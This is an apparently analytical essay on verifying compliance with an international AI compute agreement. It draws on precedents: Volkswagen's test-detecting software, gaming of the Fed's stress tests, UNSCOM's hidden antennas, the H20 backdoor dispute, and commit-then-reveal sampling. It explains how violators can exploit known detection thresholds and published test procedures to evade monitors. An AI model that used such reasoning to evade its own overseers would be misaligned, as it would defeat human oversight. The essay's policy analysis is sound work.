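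Training also now relies much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Writing those attempts uses chips in much the same way as answering users. A program that learned to recognise training from examples recorded in 2022 could mistake reinforcement learning for ordinary use, even if the developer had never read the authority's manual.

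Power readings could still help. They are cheap to collect and might catch careless violators. The total electricity consumed also limits how much work a site can have done. The authority could compare that limit with the site's declared work, a check that depends much less on recognising any pattern.

### Volkswagen and the test cycle

Volkswagen's case shows what a violator can do when it knows the details of a test. American regulators measured a new car's exhaust in a laboratory, with its driven wheels on rollers, while a driver followed a fixed sequence of speeds that the regulations listed second by second. Carmakers needed this information to design cars that would pass, and the fixed sequence made results comparable.

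Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the official emissions test, the software ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs. Volkswagen sold nearly half a million of these cars in the United States, and about 11 million cars with related software worldwide.

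The regulators' own test could not reveal the difference. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that hoped to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones, commissioned the tests that led to the discovery. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A BMW mostly met the standard. Two Volkswagens, a Jetta and a Passat, exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and 5 to 20 times respectively, although both had passed in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator.

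The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December it recalled cars for a software update. California's engineers tested the updated cars in May 2015 and found that their emissions on the road were still too high. The engineers also changed the laboratory test to repeat one part of the official cycle, and emissions rose as the test went on. The regulators then refused to approve the 2016 models until Volkswagen explained the results. The company admitted in September 2015 that its software detected the test. It later pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

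A week after making Volkswagen's violation public, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told carmakers that it would also test cars under other conditions that could occur in normal driving. Christopher Grundler, who ran its vehicle office, said the agency would not tell them what those tests were. From September 2017 the European Union required new models to pass a test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. The road test's rules are public, but traffic, weather and the exact route differ from one drive to the next.

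The old test was weak because regulators relied on a single procedure that never varied, not just because it was published. Volkswagen would have known the procedure anyway, since it had to design cars to pass it. Regulators had seen the trick by 1998, when seven makers of truck engines settled with the US government over software that relaxed emissions controls during steady motorway driving. The settlement helped pay for research on portable testing equipment, but regulators kept relying on the fixed laboratory cycle for cars.

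Outsiders could expose Volkswagen because the emissions limit was public and anyone could rent a Jetta and test it. They would not have that access to a state's data centre, so the authority would have to run surprise tests itself. If it tested models that states submitted, for example, it could publish some of the questions so that honest developers knew what to expect, and draw the rest from a secret collection that it regularly renewed.

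### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

While the EPA was hiding some of its car tests, the Federal Reserve was under pressure to reveal more about its bank tests. Michael Barr, who was then at the Treasury and is now a Fed governor, recalled in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that the tests began in 2009 as an emergency measure to restore confidence in American banks. Every year the Fed uses 21 models to estimate how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. Since 2020 this estimate has helped to set the bank's capital requirement, the share of its funding that must come from money that can absorb losses, mainly its shareholders' money. Banks generally want this requirement to be low because capital is expensive.

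The models' projected loss is an imperfect measure of the real danger. Suppose a model assumes that every loan of a certain type would lose 4% in a recession, but a bank knows that its riskiest loans of this type would lose 10%. If the bank also knows the model's formula, it could put $10 billion into these loans, which pay more interest. The test would project a loss of $400 million, but the bank would really lose $1 billion.

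Secrecy can also discourage useful activity. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) models a regulator that must choose how much to reveal about its stress tests. Banks game the regulator's models if they can see them, but if the models are hidden, banks may avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing. The regulator can solve the second problem by making the test easier, but some disclosure may still be best, for example when capital shortfalls are not very costly. According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a plain-language account of the same work, banks had complained that even their best preparation could end in an unexpected and costly failure. A cloud company that did not know what would make the authority suspicious might similarly turn down legitimate customers.

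The US government once tried full disclosure of a stress test. Its regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge companies that finance home loans, began stress-testing them in 2002. The tests never revealed the companies' enormous lack of capital, and the government had to take them over in 2008. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?*, a blog post, cites a suggestion by the economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen that the tests may have changed so little partly because the law required the regulator to disclose the model in full. If so, publication did harm by making the regulator slow to change its test, a separate danger from gaming.

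The Fed had published the general structure of its stress-test models and their main variables, but not the full equations. In December 2024 it promised to publish them. That month bank trade groups sued over the secrecy of the tests. On 24 October 2025 the Fed proposed to release each model's equations, variables and coefficients, and to seek public comment each year on the hypothetical recession used in the tests and on any important change to the models.

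Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that the Fed had acted only because a lawsuit had become inevitable. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Bowman (2025) argued that banks could not plan properly without understanding their capital requirements. She also complained that results varied unreasonably from year to year and that banks had no meaningful way to appeal. In a statement of the same title, Governor Christopher Waller (2025) similarly argued that publication would build confidence in the test's fairness and that public comments would improve the models. He added that the rules affect how much banks can lend.

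Barr opposed the proposal and gave ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), several of them about gaming. He expected banks to move into assets whose risks the models underestimated, and to make their balance sheets look safer for the day of the test. Because banks would all see the same formula, they might buy the same assets and become vulnerable to the same shock. They might also neglect their own methods of measuring risk.

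Barr's other main worry was that the test would stop adapting. The Fed would have to consult the public before any important change, and banks would complain about models that were too strict while ignoring those that were too lenient. He thought this pressure toward leniency had already begun, because some of the new models projected smaller losses than the old ones, a difference worth about $115 billion in capital. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. He also warned that the Fed could not take back the details once published, even if the comments persuaded it that publication was a mistake.

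The Fed accepted that banks could use the models to reduce their capital requirements and that risks might build up where the models were weak. Its staff also acknowledged that the process might delay important changes to the models (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*). The Fed concluded that the benefits justified the costs, but Barr objected that it had not tried to estimate the effect of gaming.

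The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) does propose two precautions. The test would use each bank's balance sheet from 30 September instead of 31 December, and the Fed would publish the imaginary recession around 15 October, too late for banks to change those figures. The figures would, however, be three months older. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden imaginary market crash, which the Fed applies to whatever they held on a single day. The Fed had chosen that day from a five-month period and proposed to choose it from a full year, which would make it harder for banks to look safe only on the day tested. These precautions follow the middle position, since the Fed would publish the formula but fix the evidence first or keep its date unpredictable.

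### What the Fed has decided since

The Fed's 2026 stress test fell between its old calendar and its new one. The Fed published the proposed recession scenario in October 2025, but the test would still use banks' balance sheets from the end of December. Governor Lisa Cook compared this to giving banks a preview of the test and time to change their answers. In her *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), she said banks might temporarily reshuffle their investments to reduce the projected losses.

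On 4 February 2026 the Fed approved the final recession scenario for its 2026 stress test, in which American unemployment rises to 10%, and decided not to use the results to set new capital requirements. Each bank would keep its existing stress capital buffer, the part of its requirement that depends on the test, until 2027, when models that took account of public comments would be ready (Federal Reserve, 2026). Cook thought this reduced the incentive to game the test. Barr voted against both decisions. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026), he said that freezing the requirements at outdated levels was the stagnation he had predicted.

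The Fed adopted the reforms by 6 votes to 1 on 30 September 2026, according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). The final rules closely resembled the proposals. Banks with large trading businesses will now face two hypothetical market crashes each year, and the Fed will count whichever costs a bank more. From 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results. It expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially altering total capital. Barr again dissented, warning that the Fed would be relying on a test that lacked credibility, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*.

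Banking groups welcomed the rules, and on 3 December they told the court that they were dropping their lawsuit, according to Hill (2026) in *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wanted a different solution. 鲍 reported for a Chinese financial news site, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, that Appel considered the test increasingly hollow and wanted the Fed to use it as a flexible way to find weaknesses instead of to set capital requirements. The 2027 test will be the first to use models that the public has had a chance to comment on, so there is no evidence yet of how much banks will game the published formulas.

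### Why a bank is easier to test than a state

The Fed can see most of what it is testing. A large bank must send it up to 17 detailed reports a year, some of which describe individual loans. If a bank moves into assets that the formula treats too leniently, the move appears in those reports, and the Fed can correct the formula. Such a move is usually legal. A state that hides a training run tries to keep the violation out of every record, so the authority would get no such warning.

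The Fed's models also both measure a bank's risk and determine how much capital the law requires it to hold, so publishing them is partly publishing the rule. Much of Bowman's argument is that people should know what the law requires of them. An AI authority would meet that standard by publishing its limit on training runs, and would not have to explain how it identified a run from a power reading. Her point about appeals would still apply if the authority punished a state based on such a reading.

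Barr's fears about gaming are more serious for an AI authority than for a bank supervisor, because one successful violation might be irreversible. The Fed's precaution of collecting the evidence before publishing the test resembles the sealed daily logs described earlier. The authority could also wait until it had received the logs to announce which feature of them it would examine.

### Secrets that nobody can replace

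Human sources are the clearest example of a detection method that publication would destroy. From 1985, Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold the Soviet Union the names of most of the agency's important sources there, and the Soviet authorities executed at least ten of them. The CIA could not replace these people the way it could replace a cipher key, because a new source needs access to the secret and a reason to take the risk, and finding one may take years.

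The authority could still publish much of the method. An engineer who discovers a forbidden training run needs to know whom to tell, what protection to expect and whether there is a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, publishes such terms for people who report fraud. It pays them 10–30% of the money collected in large cases and must protect their identities. By 2024 it had paid them more than $2 billion. Violators can read the terms too, which may make them trust their own staff less. The authority would have to hide informants' names and any detail that only one person could have supplied.

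The exact limits of national technical means are also hard to replace. Everyone knows that satellites can detect heat, but a violator would like to know how much heat a site can give off before they detect it. Suppose it needs 60 megawatts for a secret training run and knows only that the smallest site satellites can detect is between 5 and 20 megawatts. To be safe, it must build 12 sites of 5 megawatts. If it learned that the true limit was just above 15, it could build four. Fewer sites would need fewer builders, staff and connections, any of which could expose the violator. Once the limit was known, the owner of the satellites could not easily make it uncertain again.

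States have made agreements that depend on such instruments but do not describe them. In the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or to impede verification through deliberate concealment. The treaty did not list the instruments, and no American president publicly acknowledged photographing the Soviet Union from satellites until 1978. Both governments could accept this because each had its own satellites. Most members of a world AI authority would not have detection instruments of their own and would have to rely on what other states told them.

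## Whether states can trust a method they may not see

During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow could tolerate each other's secret instruments partly because those instruments were in space. A world AI authority would want some of its instruments inside the data centres of the states it monitors. If it asked a government to accept a sealed box and explained only that the box detects training runs, the government might fear that the box also collects other information and passes it to a rival. It might also fear a false alarm that nobody outside the authority could disprove.

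### Antennas in the camera relays

The fear of spying has a precedent. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to rid Iraq of its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Its monitoring system grew to cover more than 300 Iraqi arms installations and research facilities. At first the cameras recorded onto tapes that inspectors drove out to collect. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio, so inspectors could see distant sites almost live.

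Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives. They had hidden antennas in the relays to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops, which travel in narrow beams that aircraft and satellites have trouble intercepting. They had also placed some of the relays near important points in the military network. The messages mattered to American military planners but generally had nothing to do with forbidden weapons.

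UNSCOM's leaders knew about a separate operation that used commercial scanners to listen to the Iraqis hiding evidence from inspectors, but they did not know about the antennas. American officials told Gellman that they had not wanted their access to depend on a multinational body that might stop operating. They had considered the risk of discrediting arms control and judged discovery unlikely.

Gellman relied on documents and anonymous officials. The White House maintained that it acted only to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether it had kept information from the commission, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, did not believe the story. He pointed out that Iraqi technicians dismantled the relay stations all the time and would have noticed anything that did not belong. If the story is true, the Iraqis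 could open the equipment and still miss the antennas, perhaps because they had no agreed list of parts to check it against.

Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and it stopped cooperating with them in October 1998, before these reports appeared. The revelations therefore did not end the inspections, but they made them harder to restart. The Arms Control Association thought the revelations might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. In March 1999, a UN panel recommended that the commission use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq weapons inspections 1991 1998* reports that the body that replaced UNSCOM could not share classified information with intelligence agencies.

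A world AI authority could hire its own inspectors, but it would find it hard not to depend on governments for equipment, as UNSCOM did. Few companies outside the United States and its allies can design or make the most advanced chips, and those countries would gain the most from a hidden antenna in a Chinese data centre.

### The H20 dispute

China has already raised this fear about the H20, a less powerful AI chip that the American company Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington lifted a block on sales of the chip, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia. It demanded that the company explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting material, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

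The regulator's announcement, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking. It also said that unnamed American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. It did not describe any test of the chip, so the regulator was arguing mainly from what the United States wanted and what Nvidia could build.

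Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August it published a longer answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which it cited the Clipper chip as a warning and argued that hidden controls, unlike optional software that customers install knowingly, would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It was addressed as much to Washington, where some politicians wanted such controls, as to Beijing.

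The regulator had asked for proof, so a denial was of limited use to it. An AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls it an unsolved problem to prove that nobody tampered with such a chip during manufacture. Even a perfect examination of one H20 would not cover later software updates.

By 12 August the Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). They may have had other motives, such as helping Chinese chipmakers. An authority could face the same ambiguity, because a state that wanted to keep inspectors out could claim to fear a back door. The authority could expose the pretext only if it could convincingly show that no back door existed.

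The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* described trackers hidden in shipments of advanced AI chips. Court documents in a smuggling case showed one suspect telling another to check a shipment for trackers, so some smugglers were already looking for them. The reports also gave honest buyers a new reason to distrust their deliveries.

Nvidia has since moved towards tracking. In December 2025 Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had built the optional location software described earlier. An American bill, the Chip Security Act, would require chipmakers to track advanced processors. In March 2026 the semiconductor industry's trade group called the bill's requirements potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had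 told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

On 30 November 2026, under pressure from Congress over smuggling, Nvidia announced that some AI data centres outside the United States would have to use its tracking tool. The tool verifies which chips a company has and where they are, for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The announcement shows how quickly a company can make an optional feature compulsory for some of its customers, though it does not show that the H20 had a back door. The tool serves a single government, and a rival of that government would probably want an independent authority to run its own tool.

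### Errors and favourites

Secret evidence can also lead to a false accusation. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. His main source was an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball. German intelligence had interviewed him but would not let American officers question him, and the other governments on the Council could not question him either. Nobody found the laboratories after the American invasion, and in 2011 Curveball admitted that he had invented them.

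A detection instrument can give false alarms even if the authority is honest. Suppose the authority reads a secret sensor at each of its 400 declared sites once a month, and the sensor gives a false alarm once in every 1,000 readings. In 4,800 readings a year, the authority can expect about five false alarms even if every state complies. An accused state that knew this could argue that its case was probably one of the five. If the authority kept the error rate secret, or had never measured it, the state could only deny the violation, which a guilty state would also do.

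Staff who had recommended an expensive sensor would have a motive to keep quiet about its failures, and classification would make that easy. The authority could also use secrecy to choose whom to punish. It might ignore an alarm in a country that pays much of its budget, or falsely claim that it had picked a rival's sites for inspection at random.

States could detect crude favouritism by counting visits. Suppose the authority inspects 100 of the 400 sites at random each year, and one state has 100 of the sites. That state should receive about 25 visits a year. A fair draw would give it at least 40 visits less than once in 5,000 years, so 40 visits would be strong evidence of bias. But a fair draw would give it at least 30 visits in about 12% of years, so a modest bias could go unnoticed for a long time.

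### Examining the equipment together

Nuclear disarmament researchers have worked on both fears since the 1990s. An inspector can check that a container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement could reveal how the warhead works. One answer is an "information barrier", a device that takes the full measurement but shows the inspector only a green or red light. The host has to trust that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector has to trust that the host has not rigged it to show green. In a project that began in 2007, British and Norwegian researchers built such a barrier together, so that both sides would know its components.

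The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over each other's territory to take photographs, used a simpler version of the same idea. Bucknall and colleagues note that the country about to be photographed could inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it was unarmed and carried only the agreed sensors with the agreed resolution. That country could also insist on supplying the aircraft itself.

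If the authority delivered sensors in batches, a host could take some apart without destroying the ones in use. Suppose the authority delivers ten supposedly identical sensors, and the host picks one at random to install and three others to dismantle. If the authority has bugged one sensor, there is a 10% chance that the host installs it. Bugging more sensors raises the chance that the host installs a bugged one, but also the chance that it dismantles one. The authority does best by bugging two, which gives it only a 13% chance of getting a bug installed undetected. This calculation assumes that the host recognises a bug when it sees one, which is reasonable for an antenna but not for a few altered transistors.

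*A system overview* therefore proposes avoiding complicated equipment wherever possible. Its devices for copying network traffic would be simple and impossible to reprogram. Several of them, from separate supply chains, would compute the same fingerprints, so tampering with one would produce a mismatch. Its radio and sound sensors could send the verifier only an alarm.

Joint examination can convince the host and the inspector that the units they examined match the agreed design, but other governments have to take their word for it. The examination does not show that the sensor can detect a disguised training run, and both sides still have to guard the installed units against later tampering.

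The main drawback of letting a host state take a sensor apart is that the state learns how it works. Once the hosts had examined the authority's power sensors, the authority would lose any advantage it had gained from keeping the design secret, although the hosts might not have accepted the sensors without examining them.

As a compromise, the host could check only what leaves the box. It could provide the single cable that connects the sensor to the outside and read every message, and the agreement could limit the sensor to one yes-or-no signal a day. That would leave little room for spying. But if the host could see the signal immediately, it could run different jobs on its chips and watch which ones triggered an alarm to work out what the sensor measured. Delaying the signals by a month would slow these experiments, but it would also delay any warning. This arrangement would also not reassure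 a host that feared a false alarm.

### Committing to a draw in advance

The authority can prove that it chose sites fairly, without revealing its choices early, by a method cryptographers call commit-then-reveal. The method needs a seed, a long random number that a public program turns into a list of sites.

1. The authority picks a seed and publishes the seed's cryptographic fingerprint. Nobody can work out the seed from the fingerprint, and the authority cannot find a different seed with the same one.
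2. It runs the program on the seed and on a fixed list of declared sites, and inspects the sites that the program selects.
3. After the inspections it publishes the seed. Anyone can check that the seed matches the fingerprint, run the program and compare the result with the inspections that took place.

This proves to everyone, including states that distrust the authority, that it chose the sites before the inspections began and did not secretly skip any. States would then have reason to believe the inspection rate it announced.

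The seed has to be long. If the authority instead published the fingerprint of a site's number, a violator could compute the fingerprints of all 400 numbers and see which one matched.

An authority could still cheat in the first step by privately trying thousands of seeds until it found one that sent 40 of the 100 inspections to a rival, which would take an ordinary computer less than a minute. To prevent this, the program could combine the seed with a second number that nobody knew when the authority published the seed's fingerprint, such as the result of a later public lottery. The authority could not then pick a seed to suit the result, and nobody else could predict the draw because the seed would still be secret. Using a new seed every week would limit the damage if an employee leaked one.

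A public program also lets outsiders find honest mistakes. In May 2011 the US State Department cancelled the results of its annual visa lottery after telling about 22,000 people that they had won. Because of a programming error, about 90% of the winners had come from the first two days of a month-long application period. Someone who could read and run the program might have noticed the error before the draw, but commit-then-reveal would not have prevented it.

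The technique covers only the draw. It does not show that inspectors did their work honestly, or that a visit outside the draw followed a genuine tip. If the authority gave suspicious sites a higher chance of inspection, it would have to reveal those chances along with the seed, or ask outsiders to trust its weighting.

The authority could commit to its secret rules in the same way. It could publish the fingerprint of its manual before using the manual against anyone. The manual would include the threshold at which a power reading counts as suspicious, so if a state later disputed an accusation, reviewers could confirm that the authority had not moved the threshold to catch it.

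*Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Joshua Kroll and six colleagues, took this further by suggesting that a government could commit to a secret decision rule, then give each person a mathematical proof that it had applied that rule to their data, without disclosing the rule. An accused state could receive a similar proof. It would learn that the authority had not singled it out, but not whether the rule was any good.

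### Comparing warheads without seeing them

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston adapted the idea to physical objects. They wanted an inspector to be able to tell whether a warhead awaiting dismantlement was genuine without learning anything about its design. The inspector would compare it with a "template", a warhead that both sides accepted as real, perhaps because the inspector had picked it at random from a deployed missile.

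A machine fires neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors. Each detector contains tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there are no electronics to tamper with. These bubbles alone would form a kind of X-ray picture of the warhead, so the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with bubbles in the negative of that picture.

Suppose a detector with nothing in front of it would count 1,000 neutrons. Behind a thick part of the warhead only 100 get through, so the host loads that detector with 900 bubbles. Behind a thin part 800 get through, so the host loads 200. If the warhead matches the template, the inspector sees about 1,000 on every detector, as if nothing had been in the way. If the host has replaced the thick part with something lighter that lets 600 neutrons through, the detector behind it finishes at about 1,500.

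The host might try to cheat by loading the detectors with the negative of a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector tosses a coin to decide which set to use on the template and which on the warhead under test. If the host has matched one set to the fake, there is an even chance that the inspector will use that set on the template and get the wrong readings. A fake would pass one test half the time, but it would pass ten in a row less than once in 1,000 attempts.

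The 2014 paper used computer simulations. In 2016, Glaser, Goldston and two others reported a laboratory version that compared arrangements of metal cubes instead of warheads. The method convinces the inspector who tosses the coin that the two objects match, but it does not show that the template was genuine or that the host has no other warheads stored elsewhere. It protects the host's secrets but not the inspector's, since everyone can know how the test works.

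An AI authority could rarely use a template. It could check whether a data centre was running an approved model by comparing the fingerprints of the two models. But if it wanted to know whether a training run had stayed below a limit, it would have nothing to compare the run with. Mathematical zero-knowledge proofs could in principle show that a calculation obeyed a rule, but for large models they need far more computation than the work they check. *A system overview* treats them as a second choice until they mature. The proofs would also cover only the records that the operator put into them.

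*Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* argues that if a check demonstrably reveals nothing that an organisation may legitimately hide, refusing it amounts to a confession. A reader replied that a sufficiently paranoid organisation regards any outside access as a risk, and that people who propose a check often have to show that the risk is low. Iraq's history fits the reply better. It was hiding weapons programmes from UNSCOM in the 1990s, but it was also right that foreign intelligence services were using the inspections against it. Under an AI agreement, a refusal would be stronger evidence of a violation if the host had first had a real chance to test the equipment.

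### Publishing later, or to a few people

The authority could also publish the design of a method at a set time, such as five years after it removes the last sensor of that type. A fingerprint of the manual published earlier would prove that nobody had rewritten it since. Staff who knew that outsiders would eventually read their work might take more care and be less willing to favour a friendly state.

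The proof would be available to everyone, but too late for many purposes. In 1995 the United States declassified more than 860,000 photographs from its first generation of spy satellites, the last of which had flown in 1972. Historians learned a great deal from them, but they would have been little help to a government that needed to check an American accusation in 1965. A state that the authority wrongly punished could clear its name after ten years, but by then the sanctions might have ruined its AI industry. Publishing the old design could also reveal something about its successor if both measured the same thing.

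The authority might keep postponing publication. To make that harder, it could give the member states an encrypted copy of the method and split the key among nine of them, so that any five could open it. But five of them could also open it early, so the authority would have to choose the nine carefully.

The authority could also rely on closed review by named experts. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on the national security website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) wants tests of a verification system to follow agreed assumptions about the violator, disclose who paid for them and allow others to replicate them. To test doubts "without publishing an evasion manual", he proposes giving sensitive tests to a panel whose members have security clearance or the trust of both sides. The panel would keep the methods secret but publish its findings with their range of uncertainty.

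Reviewers could also check for favouritism. The authority could record every alarm in a log and publish the log's fingerprint each day. The panel would later compare the alarms with the accusations and ask why some alarms had led to none.

A closed review panel convinces only those who trust its members, and it may judge only part of a system, as the Clipper chip's reviewers did. Reviewers can also confirm that a design is sound without checking that the sensor in a given building follows it, which joint examination can do.

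Since the late 1990s, lawyers called special advocates have been able to see secret evidence in some British immigration and security cases and argue against it on the accused person's behalf. Once they have seen it, they generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission, which makes it hard to discover an innocent explanation that only the accused would know. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that detainees must at least learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. An accused state would also need enough detail to respond. For example, it would need to know the date and building of a suspected training run to explain that its engineers had been testing a new cooling system there that week. But those details might also let it guess which sensor had detected the activity.

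### What each assurance gives away

Daley's essay also contains the strongest objection to these techniques. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size. To check that a run stayed below that size, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computers in a crisis and which sites do secret work.

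A government that fears this will restrict what the monitor sees, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can use that doubt to demand closer monitoring, which revives the original fear. AI makes this worse, in Daley's view, because the analysis that finds hidden training runs can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. A government also has to consider what a rival might infer from stored data years later.

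Commit-then-reveal is the least vulnerable to this objection. A random seed contains no information about any state's chips or models, and publishing it after the inspections reveals only where inspectors have already been. The proof that the authority applied the same secret rule to everyone also reveals very little. Both techniques check the authority's decisions, so they do not have to expose information about the host state.

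The objection is stronger against checks on the host's work, even if each check gives only a yes or a no. If a rival could repeatedly ask whether a laboratory had used more than a given amount of computing, and choose a new amount each time, it could halve the possible range with each question. After ten answers it would know the true figure to within about a thousandth of the original range. The agreement would therefore have to set both the question and the number of times anyone could ask it. Daley points out that even then, a series of reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Zero-knowledge techniques limit what a single check reveals, but not what a rival can infer by combining the result with satellite images, hiring and published research.

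Joint examination reveals the most, because the host learns the sensor's design and the inspector's engineers learn something about the building where they install it. Delayed publication reveals a method only after it is out of use, so it helps a violator only if the replacement is similar. Closed review gives secrets to a few more people, any of whom could leak them.

Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable. He wants the authority to measure it before states sign anything, and to give each inspected state a way to check what inspectors collected and kept. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but that work does not show that the same could be done across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. Daley thinks AI would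 need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with separate national trials.

States would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a seismologist. The two governments had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have needed the inspections. Commit-then-reveal could have shown both governments that an inspector had chosen sites fairly, but not whether three visits were enough.
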